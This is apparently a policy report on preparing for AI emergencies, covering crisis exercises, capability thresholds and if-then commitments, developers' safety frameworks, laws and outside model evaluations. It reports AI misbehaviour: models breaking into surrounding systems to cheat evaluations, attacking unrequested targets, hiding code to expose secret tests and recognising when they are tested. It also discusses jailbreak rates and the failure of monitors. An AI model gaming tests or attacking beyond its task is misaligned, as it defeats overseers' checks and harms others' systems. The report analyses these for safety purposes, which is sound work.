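- rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
- more resilient infrastructure, including backup systems and secure communications
- a detailed response plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems

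Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by turn 2, so they stressed preparing beforehand. All four groups wanted a back channel to China. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Supporters saw this as civil defence, while opponents feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

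### Other scenarios and government exercises

RAND has used the same format for very different crises. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about the first year of the series, and the total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, cover a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the pandemic scenario ten times with 119 participants.

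European governments have taken part as well. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks, so the players had to consider acting against a company that their own government had funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

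In 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The exercise led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

Girven said that RAND would eventually combine the findings from its scenarios. The separate reports already allow a rough comparison.

| Scenario | Runs | What participants lacked | What they asked for |
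|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | The attacker's identity | Rapid analysis and attribution |
| Two Moonshots (race to AGI) | 6 | Proof of the claims about AGI | Ability to check such claims |
| Viral Uplift (AI-generated virus) | 10 | Sufficient warning of biological threats | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | 3 | A trustworthy assessment of the model | Independent evaluation, agreed thresholds for a crisis |

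In three of the four scenarios, participants wanted governments to be able to judge AI systems without relying on the developer or a rival state. This is useful evidence, but it partly reflects how the scenarios were designed. If the organiser withholds the attacker's identity, participants will naturally ask for better attribution. The gap may well be real, but an exercise built around it can't show that it matters more than one the exercise left out.

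The European request for thresholds is more persuasive because it was based on how the officials behaved. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also found international negotiations too slow to help. Both problems could arise in almost any AI emergency.

### Exercises at AI companies and research groups

Companies would also need to practise their part of a response plan. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios report from October, Curi (2026) says that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through what might follow a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, but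 said it doesn't consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, so its involvement is unconfirmed.

According to Curi, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. The companies expect a public and political revolt and want to influence the laws that would follow. Rehearsing the political aftermath would do little to help an engineer stop a runaway model or reach the right official at night. OpenAI's exercises may cover those tasks, but the company's brief statement gives no details. Governments could find out by asking developers to rehearse an emergency call with them.

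The AI Futures Project uses exercises mainly to explore how AI development might unfold. About 25 of them informed its *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and it offers to run the exercise for others. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* is a public event from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Its scenario begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that matches its best engineers at coding. Participants play the US government, China, and the company's leadership and safety team, among others.

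In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. He points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so an exercise like this may make a capable AI look easier to defeat than it would be. The results also aren't independent evidence for the AI 2027 scenario, because the scenario drew on earlier exercises and now shapes later ones.

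Intelligence Rising, an older game about AI futures, has more documented games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between developers or states destabilise the game, and they concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These are the facilitators' own impressions, and the game's rules may have encouraged the same patterns each time.

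### Do exercises improve performance?

Participants may leave an exercise more confident and better informed, for example about which agency can order a shutdown, but neither confidence nor knowledge guarantees a better response in a real emergency. Confidence can also rise while knowledge stays the same, which could make officials slower to ask for help.

Testing participants before an exercise and again some months later is a fairly easy way to measure what they learned. Measuring whether the exercise improved their performance in a real emergency is much harder, because emergencies are rare and nobody can rerun one without the training. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had rehearsed anything like the Hugging Face attack, and even if it had, they couldn't tell how long its response would have taken without the rehearsal. Exercises held before real pandemics and hurricanes allow a more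 direct comparison.

A government could test one part of its performance without waiting for a disaster. It might choose ten of its twenty regional offices at random for training, then send all twenty the same unannounced practice alert six months later. If the trained offices reached the duty officer in 20 minutes on average and the others took two hours, that would be good evidence that training improves this step, but much weaker evidence that it improves ministers' decisions.

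Smith and colleagues recorded participants' discussions, but didn't test their knowledge before and after the exercise or study how they handled real emergencies later. Their report is therefore evidence about gaps in American preparedness, but not about whether the 50 participants would now handle an attack better.

Exercises can also teach the wrong lesson. Every Robot Insurgency group learned in turn 2 that rogue AI was responsible. An official who remembers this might be too quick to rule out China in a real attack. Organisers could reduce this risk by varying the culprit between runs.

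### What four runs can and cannot show

A few runs can find many gaps because a gap needs to come up only once. If a group has probability p of noticing a particular gap, the chance that at least one of n independent groups notices it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.3, a single run finds the gap 30 percent of the time and four runs find it about 76 percent of the time. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, all four groups proposed large-scale coordination with companies and other countries in turn 2, but participants in only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed for it. RAND could easily have missed this gap with fewer runs. This example also shows that the number of groups that mention a gap is a poor measure of its importance.

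Comparing policies takes far more runs. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70 percent of exercises and another in 40 percent, and an organiser tries each twice. The better policy will come out ahead only 56 percent of the time. The two will tie 31 percent of the time, and the worse one will win the rest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the organiser would need about 40 runs of each. At 12 participants and two hours a run, that would take about 1,900 hours of participants' time, compared with the 1,400 or so that Girven reported for RAND's first 52 runs. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes plans for an online version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, which could make large numbers of runs easier to organise, although online volunteers may not decide as ministers would.

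Even 80 runs in RAND's format couldn't identify the best policy, because RAND wrote both turns in advance. A group that prepared for war with China in turn 1 and a group that isolated data centres would get the same news in turn 2. Participants can say which choices they regret, but they never see what those choices would have caused. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between groups might come from those changes.

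An organiser could also change a group's recommendation by changing who is invited. RAND sought people interested in AI policy or national security, partly through recommendations, and two-thirds of those who came were analysts. In the Two Moonshots scenario, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

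Smith and colleagues accept that judging which policies are best would take many more runs. They suggest giving future groups a rapid way to identify the attacker, or a version of the scenario with better-protected infrastructure. RAND could assign these versions to groups at random and compare their decisions. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly still chose to mobilise against China, that would be a strong reason to doubt that rapid identification alone would prevent a mistaken war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* argues more broadly that experimental games can provide evidence about how people behave under pressure.

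## Setting safety standards that trigger action

A good safety standard settles in advance the kind of question that delayed the officials in the FlowGPT exercises. It sets a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer must take specified measures. It also needs five other parts, and a gap in any of them lets a developer avoid those measures.

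| Part | Invented example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Unskilled criminals break into company networks | Nobody knows what the test should measure |
| Capability threshold | The model completes a whole network attack unaided | People argue about whether the rule applies |
| Test | 30 attempts on a simulated network, with a fixed computing budget | The developer can choose a convenient test afterwards |
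| Required measure | Only vetted security firms may use this ability | A crossing leads to an announcement and nothing else |
| Deadline | Before release, or within 14 days for use inside the company | Safeguards arrive after the model |
| Outside checker | A public body that can repeat the test and read the records | The developer judges itself |

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. If the measure isn't ready, the developer delays release or further development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

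His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must protect the model's weights so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor store it.

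The ideal test would ask novices to build the weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the measures required once a model gets close to the threshold. The buffer has to be at least as long as the safeguards take to build. OpenAI first released a model it treated as "High" in cyber ability in February 2026, and it designated its first "Critical" model in September. To be ready in time for the Critical model, any safeguard that took more than seven months to build would have had to be started before the High level.

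People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment, because those who expect dangerous models soon expect it to require safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than tests. But Karnofsky doesn't think voluntary promises will hold back companies racing for large profits, and he expects regulation to be necessary. He also thinks such commitments are poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents.

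By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had promised to write one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out is a demanding standard, because the developer has to act before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous.

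### How far the thresholds differ

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers.

| Developer and level | Cyber threshold | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Likely harm |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The model's ability |
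| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model's ability |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | – |

The same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google's threshold. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but it has not committed to a particular safeguard for any result. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which nine of 12 published policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

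Thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare each new model with existing AI, because a series of small steps can make a dangerous level of risk seem normal. If a company accepts any model that raises risk by no more than 10 percent over the previous one, risk can grow 2.6-fold over ten models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

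Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, which companies could exceed. Their lowest cyber threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which a model can use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes). Companies would need enhanced safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

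The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the chosen type of interval, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25 percent. Requiring a bound above 1 percent would fix this, since a model would then need two successes in ten.

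Ten attempts are also too few to clear a model. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts would fail all ten about 60 percent of the time. A standard therefore has to set the number of attempts as well as the passing score.

They also estimate how much a developer would have to restrict access after a crossing. For each route of attack, they calculate

expected annual harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

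and then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They scale the result by how widely the developer offers the model. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, they find that access would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of the level under public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The estimate of damage has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the lower figure, the same calculation would allow about 7.5 percent. They also chose most of the other inputs themselves, for illustration. The calculation is more useful as a list of things for auditors to measure, such as how often a banned user gets an account, than as a limit on access.

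The method doesn't yet work for biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on an observed acceleration in AI progress.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The fullest test of an if-then commitment so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

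| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
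| 3 September | Began a limited release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did well again, and along the way it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

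Some changes clearly followed from the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the weights. From 7 August, the company also monitored every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation. When it released Astra, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

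OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The two-week training pause is weaker evidence that the threshold worked, because OpenAI might well have paused without one. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, and on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the attack.

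The threshold also did not stop all work on Astra. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and released the model 27 days after its first warning. Compliance with the rule to halt depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders had no finished standard for checking the decision.

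OpenAI also made the decision itself. Under the 2025 framework, a group of its own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but the framework gives outsiders no veto.

Of the six parts, OpenAI had a clear threat, a threshold and extensive tests, but lacked a required measure written in advance, a fixed deadline and an independent checker. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called the standard for High models "super vague" because nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough.

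On 5 November, soon after the designation, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model with Critical abilities built to find and exploit software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. If vetting works, this is a sensible result, because defenders get the ability before most attackers do. But the threshold then mainly controls who has access, and its value depends on how well OpenAI checks its customers.

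### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

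Anthropic's case rests on what it calls "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one careful company stops while others continue, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. Karnofsky had anticipated this in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the commitments came close to building more capable models.

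Critics can reply that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause. Anterola and colleagues warn that weaker conditions at one company pressure the others to match them. If each company continues because the others are making progress, they can all continue even though each sincerely prefers to stop.

OpenAI's escape clause is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and added conditions like these, although a company that falls behind would still be tempted to interpret them in its own favor.

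Later events make it hard to say how much the written pledge mattered. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident. So a company without the pledge chose to slow down, while OpenAI kept its rule but continued some of the work the rule appeared to cover. Two companies are too few to show that pledges are useless, and without one, a company can end its delay whenever it chooses and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

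### Safety cases

After a model crosses a threshold, someone has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and rail industries have long used them. AI developers' frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

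A safety case for Astra might claim that criminals cannot use it for serious attacks. One piece of evidence is that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 percent. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still get through at least once with probability

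1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

The case therefore has to rely on monitoring as well as refusals. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 0.4 percent of harmful requests get past both, but if the tricks that get past the monitor also get past the model's refusals, the figure is 5 percent. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the safeguards together.

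A second claim would be that Astra won't attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI simulated the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and gave the models a chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but no number of tests can prove that the rate is zero. After 100 tests without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. OpenAI also based the tests on a known incident, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

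A safety case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, but it loses much of that advantage if the only reviewers work for the developer. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reported a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 percent agreed that AGI developers should commission third-party audits. The questions were abstract, which probably raised agreement, since respondents did not have to say what an auditor could see or whether it could block a release.

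### What the law adds

Laws can set deadlines, require someone to check compliance, and penalize violations. So far they have mostly done this for developers' own promises, without setting thresholds that apply to all developers.

| Instrument | Main duties | Start | Checker | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
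| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
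| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026 | The auditor | None |

Developers can voluntarily sign the European code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, define levels of risk and report to the AI Office. The code sets time limits for a first incident report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

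California's law makes a company's framework enforceable, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, it doesn't penalise a company for missing a shared minimum. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a more ambitious framework contains more promises to break. A company can also avoid a violation by openly withdrawing a pledge before breaking it. California's penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is $600 million.

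A reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by almost four weeks. But the agent did little visible damage, so a law that defines incidents by deaths, injuries or large losses might not have required a report.

The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could still find problems, but no court can make a company act on them.

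Europe has a separate incident rule, Article 73 of the AI Act, for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus law postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is less clear whether Article 73 was postponed too. Under the Commission's original proposal, it would still apply from August 2026, because the proposal postponed three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But those sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a regulator would struggle to enforce the reporting duty before they apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own reporting duty under Article 55, which the proposal did not postpone.

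### Formal standards and the risk of freezing poor practice

The 2023 survey outlined a simple path from practice to law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt them. It warned that these steps often overlap. For frontier AI, laws in California and Europe came before formal standards for the most dangerous abilities.

Formal standards take years because national delegations have to agree on a draft, answer comments and vote. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for standards to support the AI Act, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. That delay was a major reason for postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Standards for frontier AI are even harder to write because experts have few settled practices to draw on.

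Developers have begun to propose shared measures. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for common measurements and reporting protocols. The company's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only measure, a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. The proposal also does not specify how the requirement would be enforced.

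The objection that early standards lock in poor practice has support. Karnofsky himself warned that many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known cyber test because leading models already scored about 93 percent on it. A law that named that test in 2024 would now be of little use for distinguishing leading models.

But waiting for mature standards would have left nothing in place when Astra arrived. In a second Carnegie article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for releasing early versions of risk management and improving them, as companies do with products. Some parts of a standard also go out of date faster than others. Legislators can define the threat, the duty to act and the checker's powers in rules that last for years, and let a technical body replace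 the tests every six months.

Frequent revision also lets a company move a threshold just as its model approaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing commitments in 2020 would have demanded a pause once models behaved deceptively, and that companies should therefore pause now. This argument relies on hindsight, since nobody knows which triggers people would have chosen, and some might have been poor ones. Still, it suggests a useful rule for revisions, under which a developer could tighten its standard at once but would need to publish its reasons and get an outside body's consent before loosening it.

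## Building the means to test AI systems

A capability threshold does little to constrain a developer if only that developer can tell whether a model has reached it. Checking requires an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In late 2026, the main testers outside the companies are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a few small independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

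### From a danger to a score

An evaluation of a dangerous capability has eight steps, and no outside tester controls all of them.

| Step | What it needs | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ability | People who understand the threat | Developers, government institutes, specialists such as SecureBio |
| Write tasks | Engineers, secret answers, independent checks | METR, for software and AI research |
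| Time skilled people | Paid specialists | METR, mostly for tasks shorter than a day |
| Obtain the model | The developer's consent, a secure connection | METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute by agreement; US agencies where developers volunteer |
| Draw out full performance | Supporting software, computing, a version without safeguards | Developers, and outsiders to whom they give that version |
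| Run it in a sealed environment | Isolated machines, monitored connections | Test software is free; secure sites are the weak point |
| Report uncertainty | Statisticians, people who check for cheating | METR, developers |
| Hand over the result | Someone who can delay or restrict the model | Developers' managers; the European Commission for the EU market |

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network without human help. Evaluators test this with tasks that have a checkable result, such as reading a hidden file on a simulated network. They keep the tasks private, because a model trained on the answers would look more capable than it is.

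Timing people on the same tasks lets the score be expressed in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. These people have never seen the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who knew the code would probably finish sooner.

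Testers need more access to a model than an ordinary account gives them. A model that refuses harmful requests looks safer than it would be in the hands of someone who can get past its refusals. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test for unrequested attacks, Sol had done worse than Astra. The two tests were set up differently, but their disagreement is a good reason to have more than one tester. In the United States, developers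 give such early access voluntarily, so CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, can't count on it.

To get a model's best performance, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set so that the adjustments don't inflate the score. The choice of scaffold can affect the score. When METR (2026) moved from its own software to Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it compared five models on both, and two of them scored significantly lower on Inspect.

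METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to review suspicious runs. METR says its capacity is limited, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no published result. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

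### Running out of long tasks

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon (the task length at which P(t) is one half), and b sets how fast P(t) falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. Evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than h to locate it. When a model passes nearly every task in the suite, the curve could cross 50 percent almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks.

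*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228, but only 31 of these would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By May, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the answer. This exposed another weakness, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

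| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but because it had too few hard tasks, it relied on the long-run trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied.

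METR has since caught up to some extent. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

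Keeping up will be expensive, though perhaps less in money than in time. Suppose evaluators want 20 new tasks of 40 hours each, and pay three people $100 an hour to attempt each one:

20 × 40 × 3 × $100 = $240,000

This estimate covers only human timing, not writing and checking the tasks. METR's average also includes only successful attempts. If half the attempts failed after using their full time, getting three successes per task would cost $480,000.

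Those are small sums for this industry. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400. Timing people on 20 tasks of that length would cost about $2.4 million. Each attempt would take ten working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by about another 55 percent. A test organisation therefore has to start preparing tasks well before any model can do them.

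Estimating the times is quicker but makes the results less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of how capable a particular model is. This is a drawback for safety standards, because their thresholds are set at a level of capability. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could bias the trend.

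### Faulty tests

Some benchmark problems are broken. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4 percent of those audited, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A perfect programmer could therefore fail roughly one in six of the full set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

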